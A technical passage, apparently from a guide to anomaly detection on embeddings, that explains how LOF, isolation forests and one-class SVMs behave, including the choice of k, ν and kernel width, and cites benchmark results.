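kNN can miss such a cluster too, but only if its members are close together by the standards of the normal data. LOF can miss it even when they are far apart, as long as they are evenly spaced. Results from Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TAD-Bench*, a benchmark of text anomaly detection, seem to show both cases. They fitted detectors to data that contained the anomalies, and they observed that spam formed compact clusters in the embeddings. The ranges below are AUROCs over three OpenAI embedding models:

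| Dataset | Spam messages | kNN | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 146 of 3,578 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.38–0.40 |
| Text messages | 144 of 4,969 | 0.17–0.32 | 0.47–0.53 |

The spam emails were probably farther from their neighbours than legitimate emails were, so kNN detected them, but those neighbours were mostly other spam with similar spacing. The spam text messages were probably closer together than ordinary messages, so kNN ranked them as especially normal and LOF did no better than chance.

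Pasarkar and Dieng also fitted detectors to contaminated data. On CIFAR-10 images embedded with a vision transformer, LOF had an AUROC of 0.519, compared with 0.855 for kNN. Clustered anomalies may partly explain the gap, but the embeddings were also prepared differently for the two detectors, so the cause is unclear.

Fitting LOF only on normal data avoids this failure, because each anomaly's neighbours are normal reference vectors. An anomaly 20 units from neighbours that are typically 1 unit apart has an LOF of about 20, no matter how many copies of it are scored. Poor LOF results on contaminated data are therefore weak evidence about how well the one-class version would perform.

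### Choosing k

Breunig and colleagues recommend computing LOF for a range of k and keeping each point's highest score. They suggest starting the range at 10 or higher, and found that starting between 10 and 20 worked well on most of their datasets. With k below 10, LOF varied a lot even in Gaussian data, and some points in uniform data scored well above 1 although none were outliers.

For example, suppose k = 1 and reference vectors are usually 1.0 apart, but two of them happen to be only 0.1 apart. A normal input at distance 1.0 from one of the pair, and farther from everything else, has an LOF of 1.0/0.1 = 10. A larger k averages over more neighbours, so one close pair has much less influence.

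The upper end of their range for k is the size of the largest group of similar points that the user would still call outliers. In their example, which has groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, the group of 10 stands out strongly when k is between 10 and 35. The group of 35 looks normal until k reaches 45, when its neighbourhoods begin to include points from the group of 500.

In a clean reference set, the size of small normal groups limits how large k can be, as with kNN. At k = 45, new members of a legitimate group of 35 would look anomalous. There is also less reason to take the highest LOF over a range of k when the data is clean, because this was largely a way to find clustered outliers in the fitted data. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of normal inputs, so anyone who does this has to set the threshold using scores computed the same way.

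LOF implementations choose k differently. By default, the Java machine-learning toolkit Weka takes the maximum LOF score over k from 10 to 40. scikit-learn defaults to k = 20, and its user guide suggests a larger value, such as 35, when more than 10% of the data are outliers. A k of 35 may help with small groups of outliers, but it is far too small for a cluster of several hundred. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan set k = 30 for LOF, ten times the value they used for kNN on the same embeddings. Some increase makes sense because LOF divides one noisy distance by other noisy distances.

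As k approaches the size of the reference set, LOF stops being local. Every input then has nearly the same neighbours, so the values of R(o) are nearly the same for every input, and only R(z), now a kind of average distance to the whole reference set, affects the ranking. Differences between central inputs also disappear, because rₖ(o) is then the distance from o to almost the farthest reference vector. Few new inputs are farther from o than that, so most get the same reachability distance.

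These recommendations come mainly from two- or three-dimensional data, although Breunig and colleagues also found sensible outliers in 64-dimensional colour histograms of television images. For embeddings, k = 20 is a reasonable start if every normal group has well over 20 members. The user can then compare the rankings of held-out ID inputs for k = 10, 20 and 40. If the rankings differ greatly, the scores depend more on k than on the data, and kNN is probably safer.

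### Duplicates and very tight groups

If a reference vector has at least k exact copies besides itself, its k nearest neighbours are all at distance zero, so its mean reachability distance is zero and its density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions. scikit-learn instead adds 10⁻¹⁰ to every mean reachability distance, which avoids division by zero but leaves the duplicates with a density of 10¹⁰.

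A new copy of the duplicated input correctly scores 1. But a normal input 0.5 away, with only duplicates as neighbours, has an LOF of about five billion and outranks any real anomaly. *Fix LocalOutlierFactor's output for data with duplicated samples* (HenriqueProj, 2024) describes the problem and initially proposed raising k automatically. After review, the proposal became a warning, which scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* release notes list among the fixes. The source code issues the warning only when novelty mode is off, so one-class users never see it.

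Fewer copies do much less harm. With k = 20 and only 20 identical vectors, each one's 20th nearest neighbour is a different vector, so rₖ(o) is above zero, which keeps the reachability distances above zero too. Removing duplicates before fitting is still better.

Near-copies in the reference set can also inflate LOF scores. Suppose the set contains hundreds of delivery notices that differ only in the time of arrival, with embeddings 0.001 apart. A notice that names a new courier lies 0.02 away and has an LOF of 20. Elsewhere in the set, ordinary letters are 0.4 apart, and a letter on an entirely new subject lies 0.8 from its neighbours, so its LOF is only 2. The trivial change gets the higher score because LOF divides by the distance between neighbouring points, which is tiny among the notices.

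Adding a larger constant c to every mean reachability distance could help, much as λ limits the influence of tiny variances in the Mahalanobis distance. With c = 0.05, the notice scores 0.07/0.051 = 1.37 and the letter 0.85/0.45 = 1.89, so the letter now scores higher than the notice. But a forged notice at the same distance as the harmless one would also become harder to detect. Another option is to keep one example from each group of near-copies, but this changes the local densities and can leave a group with fewer than k members.

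### Far from all the data

The LOF score of an input z keeps rising as z moves away from the data, because R(z) grows while the R(o) of its neighbours stay about the same. But the score also depends on which reference vectors are nearest. In the two-cluster example, an input 10 units from the tight cluster scores about 100, while one 50 units from the loose cluster scores about 50. The first input ranks higher because the vectors in its nearest cluster are more closely spaced, which seems a poor reason at such distances.

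If an input between the clusters has half its neighbours in each, all 3 units away, its LOF is 3 × (1/0.1 + 1/1.0)/2 = 16.5. The tight cluster contributes 15 of this score, so adding a few tightly packed reference vectors nearby can raise it sharply.

Near the sparse edge of the reference set, by contrast, LOF can make an OOD input look more normal than kNN does. If the input lies 6 units from a few scattered normal examples whose own neighbours are 4 units away, its LOF is only 1.5. Its kNN distance is 6, which would stand out if most normal inputs had distances near 1. An OOD input's nearest neighbours may often be atypical examples like these.

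## Scoring by isolation forest

kNN and LOF both start from distances between embeddings. An isolation forest instead counts how many random cuts it takes to isolate an input. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008), reasoning that anomalies are few and different, so random cuts should isolate them quickly.

### Building the trees and the score

Each tree in the forest grows as follows:

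1. Draw a random subsample of the reference set, usually 256 vectors.
2. Pick one of the d coordinates at random, then pick a random cut between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate in the subsample.
3. Send the vectors at or below the cut down one branch and the others down the second branch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each branch until it holds a single vector or the tree reaches its height limit, which is log₂ 256 = 8 cuts.

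A new input z follows the cuts down to a leaf, and its path length is the number of cuts on the way. If the leaf still holds m vectors because the tree hit its height limit, the algorithm adds c(m), an estimate of how many more cuts it would take to separate them:

c(m) = 2H(m − 1) − 2(m − 1)/m, where H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i.

For example, an input that ends after eight cuts in a leaf with ten vectors has a path length of 8 + 3.86 = 11.86. The score compares the mean path length h̄(z) over all the trees, usually 100, with c(256), which is about 10.24:

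s(z) = 2^(−h̄(z)/c(256)).

A mean path length of 6 gives a score of about 0.67, and a mean of 10.24 gives 0.5.

### Why embeddings are hard for it

Each cut uses one coordinate. This suits a table of bank transactions, where an extreme value in a single column, such as the amount, may be suspicious on its own. But the coordinates of an embedding usually have no separate meaning, and an anomaly may differ from normal data only slightly in each of many coordinates.

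Each input also passes through few cuts compared with the number of coordinates. With 100 trees and at most eight cuts per path, the total is at most 800. If the embedding has 4,096 coordinates, at least 80% of them have no influence on that input's score, so the forest will usually miss an anomaly that is visible in only one coordinate.

Even a lucky cut has little effect. If one tree isolates the anomaly at once, shortening its path in that tree from 10 to 1, the mean over 100 trees drops by only 0.09 and the score rises from 0.500 to 0.503. If path lengths vary between trees with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the mean is about 0.2, more than twice the effect.

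Now suppose the anomaly shifts every coordinate by 0.2 standard deviations. If the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, the squared distance from the mean combines all 4,096 shifts and reaches an AUROC of about 0.90. The same distance over only 800 coordinates would reach about 0.71. The forest's 800 cuts provide even less information, because each one records only which side of a threshold the input falls on.

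Unusual combinations of ordinary values are harder still to detect. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) shows this with two clusters centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0). The forest gives low anomaly scores to the empty areas around (0, 0) and (10, 10), because 0 and 10 are common values of both coordinates. Repeated cuts on both coordinates can partly correct this in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions the chance that an input's path includes cuts on both of two given coordinates in at least one of 100 trees is about one in 3,000.

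The isolation forest often works better on real embeddings than in these examples, because their coordinates are correlated and a large change in the input tends to move many of them at once. On CIFAR-10 images embedded with a vision transformer, Pasarkar and Dieng measured an AUROC of 0.876 for the isolation forest, slightly above the 0.855 for kNN. Both detectors were fitted on contaminated data, however, which tends to hurt kNN more.

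### More trees, larger subsamples or PCA

With 1,000 trees instead of 100, an input passes up to about two cuts on each of the 4,096 coordinates, on average. But cuts on uninformative coordinates increase just as fast. If only one coordinate reveals the anomaly, that coordinate shortens the expected path by roughly 0.02 cuts at most, however many trees there are. More trees reduce the random variation in the score, but they can't separate the anomaly from normal inputs whose expected path lengths vary by more than this shortening.

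Larger subsamples add few cuts. Going from 256 to 4,096 vectors raises the height limit only from 8 to 12, so the average number of cuts per coordinate rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The main benefit of larger subsamples is better coverage of rare normal groups. If a group makes up 50 of 50,000 reference vectors, about 77% of subsamples of 256 contain none of its members.

PCA has a much larger effect. With 50 components, the forest cuts on each one up to 16 times per input on average, and a shift spread over thousands of original coordinates may show up in a single component. All retained components are equally likely to receive a cut, whatever their variance. As before, PCA may discard the directions that reveal the anomaly. Keeping all 4,096 components avoids that loss but brings the average back to 0.2 cuts per component.

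### Beyond the range of the reference data

An isolation forest also cannot tell how far an input lies outside the range of the reference data. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact expected path length for data with one coordinate and trees without a height limit. For reference values of 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 13, their formula gives:

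| New input | Where it lies | Expected path length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Inside a cluster | 3.68 |
| 6.5 | In the middle of the gap | 3.17 |
| 13 | At the outer edge of a cluster | 2.78 |
| 1,000 | Far outside both clusters | 2.78 |

Every cut lies between 0 and 13, so 13 and 1,000 fall on the same side of all of them and get the same score. The input in the gap gets a more normal score than either, although it is 3.5 from the nearest reference value. The expected path length changes linearly between two neighbouring reference values, so an input between them cannot score as more anomalous than both.

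This fault is much worse when the reference set is clean. If the value 1,000 were in the reference set, the first cut would isolate it about 99% of the time, and its expected path length would be 1.01. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that the method is effective at finding isolated points within a sample, but a one-class detector has to find points that were never in the sample it was fitted on.

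A normal embedding with 4,096 coordinates also falls outside a tree's range in about 32 of them, because each coordinate has a 2/257 probability of lying beyond the extremes of the tree's 256 reference values. An anomaly that lies a hundred times further out in the same coordinates gets no higher score.

*Anomaly Detection Forest* (Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam, 2020) describes a related weakness. When a coordinate is constant across the subsample, the algorithm cannot split on it, so a new input's value there never affects its path. Such coordinates can occur in embeddings from networks that clip features to zero.

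Their remedy is to place some cuts outside the observed range. They compared this variant with the ordinary forest on 14 tabular datasets, after removing the anomalies from the training data. The variant raised AUROC from 0.789 to 0.931 on a dataset with 16 features and from 0.791 to 0.898 on one with 64, but lowered it from 0.722 to 0.645 on another with 8. On the dataset with the most features, 275, the two were nearly equal (0.836 against 0.835). The variant addresses a real fault of one-class fitting, but these results give little reason to expect it to help on embeddings with thousands of coordinates.

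### Oblique cuts and random networks

The extended isolation forest lets cuts slant across all the coordinates. For each cut, it draws a random direction w and a random point p within the range of the data, then tests whether (z − p)·w ≤ 0. In the example with two clusters, slanted cuts removed the falsely normal areas and raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.999.

The gains on real data were smaller. Hariri and colleagues tested five datasets with 6 to 36 features, and on four of them the AUROC rose by 0.003 to 0.064. On the fifth, ForestCover, they reported a rise from 0.809 to 0.924, but all four figures for that dataset match those for one of the synthetic examples, which suggests a copying error. Xu, Pang and colleagues (*Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, 2022) later found the ordinary forest slightly ahead on the same dataset, at 0.888 against 0.872.

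*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) argues that oblique cuts are particularly effective when many features depend on one another, because axis-parallel cuts would need many steps to follow a slanted boundary. In a high-dimensional space, however, a randomly oriented cut depends on every coordinate, but only weakly on each. If the d coordinates are standardised and uncorrelated, a shift of length L typically moves an input by L/√d standard deviations along a random direction. An anomaly ten standard deviations out in one of 4,096 coordinates is therefore typically shifted by only about 0.16 standard deviations along that direction.

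Oblique cuts also make the detector sensitive to scale, since coordinates with large variances dominate the sum. Another variant, the robust random cut forest, has a similar weakness. It keeps axis-parallel cuts but picks each coordinate with probability proportional to its range (*Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests*, 2021). If one coordinate has a far wider range than the rest, most cuts will use it.

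Xu and colleagues' deep isolation forest passes the data through 50 small neural networks with random, untrained weights and grows six ordinary trees on each network's output. An axis-parallel cut in the output corresponds to a curved cut in the original space. The method also multiplies the usual score by the average distance between the input's values and the cuts on its path. This can reduce saturation, because that distance keeps growing as long as the networks' outputs do.

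Xu and colleagues compared the three methods on tables that included the anomalies during fitting. Each forest had 300 trees:

| Data | Features | Ordinary | Extended | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 30 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Network attacks, mean of four datasets | 197 | 0.751 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| R8, news texts | 9,468 | 0.853 | 0.854 | 0.930 |
| Thrombin, molecules | 139,352 | 0.905 | Out of memory | 0.913 |

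The variants helped most on the network attacks. They made almost no difference on the fraud data, whose features were already principal components. The extended forest ran out of memory on Thrombin because it stores a full direction for every cut. Each direction has 139,352 numbers, so the directions for 300 trees could take up to 85 gigabytes, and the machine had 64.

These features were not embeddings from a pretrained network, and the gains seem to transfer poorly to such embeddings. Xu and colleagues also ran the ordinary and extended forests on learned embeddings of molecular graphs, with no anomalies in the training data. The extended forest's oblique cuts raised the AUROC from 0.697 to 0.715 on one toxicity test, but on two others they lowered it from 0.619 to 0.597 and from 0.733 to 0.716.

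For deep isolation forest, the most direct evidence comes from Pasarkar and Dieng's contaminated fits. These are the mean AUROCs over five collections of images:

| Encoder | Ordinary forest | Deep forest | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.703 | 0.732 | 0.764 |
| Vision transformer | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.776 |

The deep forest beat the ordinary one on all five collections with ResNet embeddings and lost on all five with vision-transformer embeddings. kNN had the highest mean with both encoders. A user who already has a frozen encoder therefore has little reason to add 50 random networks, unless they score better in a test on similar data. The ordinary forest's average was much lower on text embeddings than on image embeddings.

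### Cost, contamination and seeds

The best reason to use an isolation forest is that it needs little computation. With the usual settings, fitting uses at most 25,600 reference vectors, and scoring an input takes at most 800 comparisons, however large the reference set is. An exact kNN search over 50,000 vectors of 768 coordinates processes more than 38 million numbers per input. The user also doesn't have to choose a distance measure or tune k, and the scale of each coordinate does not matter.

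The forest also tolerates contamination well. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* compares the classical detectors on the original features of 47 tabular datasets. The mean AUROCs were:

| Detector | Clean reference set | Contaminated reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.796 | 0.764 |
| kNN | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| LOF | 0.829 | 0.654 |

Subsampling probably explains part of this. If the broken camera's 200 grey images are in a reference set of 10,000, a subsample of 256 contains only about five of them. A cut that separates those five from the rest leaves them in a small branch near the top of the tree, so their paths stay short. On clean data, where this advantage disappears, the forest did worse than kNN and LOF.

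Liu, Ting and Zhou report in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2012) that isolation forest also works well with many irrelevant features and with no anomalies in the training data. It can do so if enough of the remaining features reveal the anomaly on their own, but there is less reason to use it on clean embeddings.

Software often includes a `contamination` setting, which moves only the threshold and leaves the trees, the scores and the AUROC unchanged. Setting it to 0.05 makes the software flag about 5% of the reference vectors, even if all of them are normal.

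The scores depend on the random seed. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the ordinary forest's AUROC had an average standard deviation of 0.013 between runs, and 0.021 on one dataset, even with 300 trees. A comparison should therefore repeat the fit with at least five seeds and report the spread. In deployment, averaging the path lengths from those fits gives the same result as one larger forest and makes the ranking more stable.

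## Fitting a one-class SVM: the boundary, ν and the kernel width

Unlike an isolation forest, a one-class SVM has no random element, but its scores depend heavily on a kernel width that is hard to choose without anomalies. Schölkopf and colleagues designed the method to find a region that contains most of the data (*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, 2001). Their earlier conference paper, *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (2000), argues that finding such a region is easier than estimating the density everywhere.

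### Separating the data from the origin

The method maps each embedding x to a point Φ(x) in another space, usually one with many more dimensions. It needs only the dot products between mapped points, which a kernel function k(u, v) = Φ(u)·Φ(v) gives without computing Φ(x). The usual choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

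With this kernel every mapped point has length 1, because k(x, x) = 1, and any two are less than 90 degrees apart, because k is always positive. A hyperplane can therefore separate all of them from the origin. The one-class SVM looks for the hyperplane w·Φ(x) = ρ that lies as far from the origin as possible, while letting some reference points fall on the wrong side:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

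subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ξᵢ is the amount by which reference point i falls short of the hyperplane, and ν, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for falling short. At the solution, w is a weighted sum of the mapped reference points, so the decision function needs only kernel values:

f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, z) − ρ.

It is positive inside the boundary and negative outside, so the anomaly score is −f(z). The weights solve a second, equivalent problem:

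minimise ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

Reference points strictly inside the boundary have zero weight, so they don't contribute to f. The rest are support vectors, and those outside the boundary all have the maximum weight, 1/(νn).

### The same boundary as a sphere

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclose the data instead of separating it from the origin. Their method, SVDD, looks for a small sphere around the mapped points and charges a penalty C for each unit by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds the squared radius. The centre is again a weighted sum of mapped points, and the squared distance of a new input from it is

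k(z, z) − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, z) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For the RBF kernel, the first term is always 1 and the last does not depend on z, so the distance rises as the weighted sum of kernels falls. If C = 1/(νn), the weights are also the same, so the two methods rank inputs identically and findings about one apply to the other. This equivalence fails for kernels where k(z, z) varies, such as the linear kernel.

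### What ν controls

ν is an upper bound on the fraction of reference points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors. Both bounds follow from the limit on the weights. With 1,000 reference points and ν = 0.05, no weight can exceed 1/50. Points outside the boundary have exactly that weight, and the weights sum to 1, so there can be at most 50 of them. For the same reason, fewer than 50 support vectors could not bring the sum to 1.

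Schölkopf and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fraction of points outside the boundary and the fraction that are support vectors both approach ν as the reference set grows. For small sets, ν can be a loose bound on both fractions. In one of their two-dimensional examples with ν = 0.1, only 3% of the points were outside the boundary, while 24% were support vectors.

Neither bound applies to new inputs. scikit-learn's default of ν = 0.5 can put up to half of the reference set outside the boundary, and the share of new normal inputs outside it may be even larger. Setting the threshold on the held-out set avoids this problem, but ν still affects the ranking through the weights.

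### From a boundary to a density estimate

At ν = 1, no weight can exceed 1/n. The n weights have to sum to 1, so each is exactly 1/n, and

f(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−γ‖z − xᵢ‖²) − ρ.

Apart from constants, this is a kernel density estimate (KDE), which places a Gaussian bump on every reference vector and averages the bumps. Each bump has a standard deviation of 1/√(2γ) in every direction. A one-class SVM with ν = 1 therefore ranks inputs exactly as a Gaussian KDE of the same width.

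The KDE and kNN both estimate density, but kNN measures the distance to a fixed number of neighbours, while the KDE measures how much reference data lies within a fixed distance scale.

Lowering ν moves the score away from density. Suppose 90% of the reference set forms one tight group and 10% forms another, with kernel values near 1 within each group and near 0 between them. The weighted sum of kernels at each group is then the total weight of its members:

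| ν | Sum at the large group | Sum at the small group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KDE) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 or less | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The KDE gives members of the small group much lower normality scores simply because there are fewer of them. At a low ν, the optimisation evens out the groups' total weights, because the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. A low ν therefore suits normal data with rare but legitimate groups, while a high ν is better for users who want rarity itself to count as abnormal.

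Xiao and Fan ran the one-class SVM and the Gaussian KDE as separate detectors in *Text-ADBench*. They report k for kNN and LOF but only the kernel type for the SVM and KDE, so a difference between the results of those last two could come from ν or from different kernel widths.

Whatever the value of ν, a one-class SVM applies a single γ to the whole reference set, which causes a problem that LOF avoids when clusters differ in density. In the earlier LOF example, neighbours were 0.1 apart in a tight cluster and 1.0 apart in a loose one. With γ = 100, the kernel value between neighbours is exp(−1) = 0.37 in the tight cluster but exp(−100) in the loose one, so every member of the loose cluster is isolated. With γ = 1, the value between loose neighbours is 0.37, but an input 0.5 from the tight cluster has a kernel value of 0.78 with each neighbour there and looks normal.

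### How γ changes the ranking

When γ is very small, exp(−γ‖z − xᵢ‖²) is close to 1 − γ‖z − xᵢ‖², and the weighted sum becomes

1 − γ(‖z − a‖² + constant), where a = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ.

The detector then ranks vectors by their Euclidean distance from a single centre a. At ν = 1, a is the mean of the reference set. At a very low ν, it is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses the set, so a few outlying vectors can determine it. Either way, the detector handles separate clusters as badly as a single Gaussian does.

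When γ is very large, the nearest reference vector dominates the sum, so in exact arithmetic the ranking approaches that of kNN with k = 1. In practice, rounding errors usually distort the ranking before γ is large enough for this to happen.

Standardised embeddings show how quickly this happens. Each coordinate has variance 1, so the squared difference between two reference vectors averages 2 per coordinate, or 2d in total. scikit-learn's "scale" setting gives γ = 1/d, which makes a typical kernel value about exp(−2) = 0.135. The table uses the distances from the 768-dimensional Gaussian example for kNN, 36.0 to the nearest of 10,000 reference vectors and 39.2 to a typical one:

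| γ | Kernel value, typical vector | Kernel value, nearest vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/768 | 0.980 | 0.983 | 1.003 |
| 1/768 ("scale") | 0.135 | 0.185 | 1.4 |
| 10/768 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 23 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶⁶⁷ | 10⁻⁵⁶³ | 10¹⁰⁴ |

With γ = 1, a typical kernel value is exp(−1536), far below the smallest positive number that double precision can represent, so the computer stores it as zero. Every reference vector then has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0 with all the others. *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* (Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues, 2017) describes this limit as severe overfitting, in which every reference vector becomes a support vector. All new inputs, normal or not, get the same score, f(z) = −ρ, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the built-in threshold rejects them all.

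At the "scale" setting, by contrast, the nearest vector counts only 1.4 times as much as a typical one, so the score behaves much like distance from the centre. Real embeddings usually vary in fewer directions, so their distances are more spread out. With 20 independent dimensions, the ratio is about 4.4, and nearby vectors noticeably affect the score.

### When the "scale" setting misjudges the width

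scikit-learn computes "scale" as 1/(d·v), where v is the variance of all the numbers in the reference matrix taken together. This includes differences between the coordinates' means, which have no effect on distances. If each of 768 coordinates had variance 1, a single mean of 180 among means near zero, as in XLNet's last layer, would raise v from 1 to about 43. A typical kernel value would then be 0.95 instead of 0.135, and the detector would do little more than measure distance from a centre.

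Length-normalised embeddings have a similar problem. Their squared coordinates sum to 1, so v is usually close to 1/d and γ close to 1. The squared distance between two embeddings is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity. If their directions are spread evenly, c averages about 0 and a typical kernel value is again exp(−2). But encoders often place all their embeddings in a narrow cone, which raises the kernel values. A typical value is exp(−0.4) = 0.67 when c averages 0.8, and exp(−0.1) = 0.90 when it averages 0.95. scikit-learn's other automatic setting, "auto", always sets γ to 1/d. This works on standardised data, but for unit vectors in 768 dimensions with an average similarity of 0.8, a typical kernel value is 0.9995.

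Subtracting each coordinate's reference mean solves both problems. For unit vectors, the subtraction should come after length normalisation. Subtracting the mean leaves every distance unchanged but makes "scale" equal to one over the sum of the coordinate variances, so the kernel value at the root-mean-square distance is always exp(−2).

### Far from the data

As an input moves away from the reference set, all its kernel values approach zero, so its one-class SVM anomaly score levels off at ρ. An isolation forest's score also levels off, whereas Mahalanobis and kNN distances keep growing.

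With γ = 1/d on standardised data, an input 4.5 times as far from the reference vectors as they typically are from one another has kernel values of about exp(−40), or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Double precision keeps about 16 significant digits, so these values are lost to rounding when ρ, around 0.1 here, is subtracted. The input then gets the same score as everything further away.

Such ties do little harm to AUROC if all normal inputs score lower. They are a problem for someone who wants to inspect the most extreme inputs first, and a bigger one when γ is too large, because normal inputs then reach the plateau too.

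The user can restore the order by scoring with the negative logarithm of the weighted sum. If r is the distance from z to the nearest support vector, then

−log Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, z) = γr² − log Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ(‖z − xᵢ‖² − r²)).

The right-hand side avoids the rounding problem because the exponential for the nearest support vector is always 1. In exact arithmetic, this score ranks inputs in the same order as −f(z), and it keeps growing with distance. Even the example with γ = 1 becomes usable with this score, as a nearest-neighbour detector.

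### Choosing γ without anomalies

*Model Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2017) notes that ordinary cross-validation cannot choose the kernel width when all the data is normal, because a boundary that accepts everything would make no mistakes on that data.

A common alternative sets γ to one over the squared median distance between reference vectors, which makes the kernel value at the median distance exp(−1) = 0.37. For standardised embeddings this is about 1/(2d), half the "scale" value. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the rule on five two-dimensional datasets and found that it worked poorly on all five. The median distance reflects the spread of the whole dataset, so the resulting bumps are too wide to follow a curved shape or separate nearby clusters. The "scale" setting has the same problem, though to a lesser degree. It is unclear how much this matters for embeddings, whose distances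 are more alike.

More elaborate rules exist. Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues (2018), in *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, compared six of them on Shuttle, a dataset with nine numerical features. They fitted SVDD to 2,000 examples of the main class and measured F1, which combines precision and recall at the detector's own threshold:

| Rule | What it looks for | γ relative to the best | F1 |
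|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | The highest F1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Modified mean | A formula based on the mean squared distance | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Trace | The width at which the fit of five cluster centres improves fastest | 1.7 | 0.96 |
| Artificial outliers | The best separation from points placed just outside the data | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Coefficient of variation | Kernel values with a high variance relative to their mean | 3.4 | 0.93 |
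| Farthest neighbour | The largest gap between nearest and farthest kernel values | 0.006 | 0.91 |
| Peak | A bend in the curve of the SVDD objective | 12 | 0.81 |

The main class makes up about 79% of the test data, so if F1 treats that class as the positive one, accepting every input would score 0.88. The farthest-neighbour rule scored barely higher, so the five-point drop from a γ about 175 times too small may understate how much worse the detector became.

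The rules can also be unstable. On Shuttle samples of the same size, the peak rule chose a width of 14 and reached an F1 of 0.96 in the 2017 paper, but chose a width of 5 and reached 0.81 a year later. The peak rule's choice depends on the grid of widths that the user tries. The coefficient-of-variation rule failed on a simulated dataset of two rings and a disc because it chose a width so close to zero that SVDD rejected every point of the test grid.

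The real datasets in the two papers had at most 57 features, and rules that work on them can overfit embeddings. For 2,000 standardised vectors, the modified mean rule gives a γ of about 4/d. With this γ, in the 768-dimensional Gaussian example, a reference vector's kernel values with the other 1,999 vectors would sum to about 0.8, less than its kernel value of 1 with itself.

The held-out ID set can reveal this kind of overfitting. The user fixes ν at, say, 0.05, fits the detector with several values of γ, and records the share of held-out inputs that falls outside each boundary. A share far above 5% means γ is too large. Choosing the largest γ that keeps the share near 5% gives the tightest boundary that still accepts normal data.

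This check has two weaknesses. It doesn't show whether a smaller γ would catch more anomalies, because any sufficiently wide boundary passes. The share can also exceed 5% at reasonable widths, because a support vector's kernel value with itself raises its score, and a new input's score has no such term. With 5,000 reference vectors and ν = 0.05, this term adds at most 0.004 to the sum. In the 768-dimensional example at the "scale" setting, the sums for normal inputs vary by only about 0.007, so 0.004 is enough to move many inputs across the boundary.

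For a KDE, the user can instead choose the γ that gives held-out ID embeddings the highest average log-density:

log p̂(z) = (d/2) log(γ/π) + log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−γ‖z − xᵢ‖²)].

Reusing that γ in a one-class SVM would be a mistake. Setting the derivative to zero shows that at the best γ, the average of γ‖z − xᵢ‖² over the vectors that contribute most is d/2. For d = 768, the kernel values for those vectors are around exp(−384). Values this small are harmless in software that works with logarithms, but they are lost to rounding when a one-class SVM subtracts ρ.

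A reasonable start is to centre the embeddings, set γ to "scale", and also try values three and ten times larger, discarding any that reject far too many held-out inputs. If the remaining settings rank the held-out inputs very differently, the ID data is not a good basis for choosing between them.

### Choosing ν

When the data is clean and the threshold is set on held-out data, ν only controls how evenly the weights are spread. A low value such as 0.05 makes rare normal groups less likely to be flagged as anomalies and leaves fewer support vectors to store. Setting ν = 1 requires no optimisation and makes the score easy to interpret as a density. The ID data can't show which value will detect more anomalies.

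Contamination can require a ν well above the share of faulty images in the data. Suppose 5 of 1,000 reference images are identical faulty ones, far from the rest. At ν = 0.01, each can have a weight of up to 0.1, so together they could have half of the total weight. If a typical kernel value among the normal images is 0.135, about 12% of the weight is enough to make the faulty images score as normal as the others. They stay outside the boundary only if their total weight is capped below 12%, which requires ν to be above about 0.042, more than eight times their share of the data.

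### Cost and approximations

The optimisation involves the kernel value of every pair of reference vectors. For 50,000 vectors, that is 2.5 billion numbers, or 20 gigabytes in double precision. Solvers avoid storing them all at once, but in practice the fitting time still grows at least with the square of the number of vectors. Scoring a new input requires one kernel value per support vector. At ν = 0.5, at least 25,000 of the 50,000 vectors are support vectors, so scoring takes at least half as much computation as an exact kNN search.

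The remedy that takes the least computation is to fit the detector to a random sample of a few thousand vectors. When γ is small enough for many vectors to contribute to each score, sampling changes their average only slightly, though it can miss rare groups.

The other approach replaces Φ(x) with a short list of m numbers whose dot products approximate the kernel. A linear one-class SVM can then fit these lists in time proportional to n. scikit-learn provides one, SGDOneClassSVM, which updates the hyperplane one example at a time.

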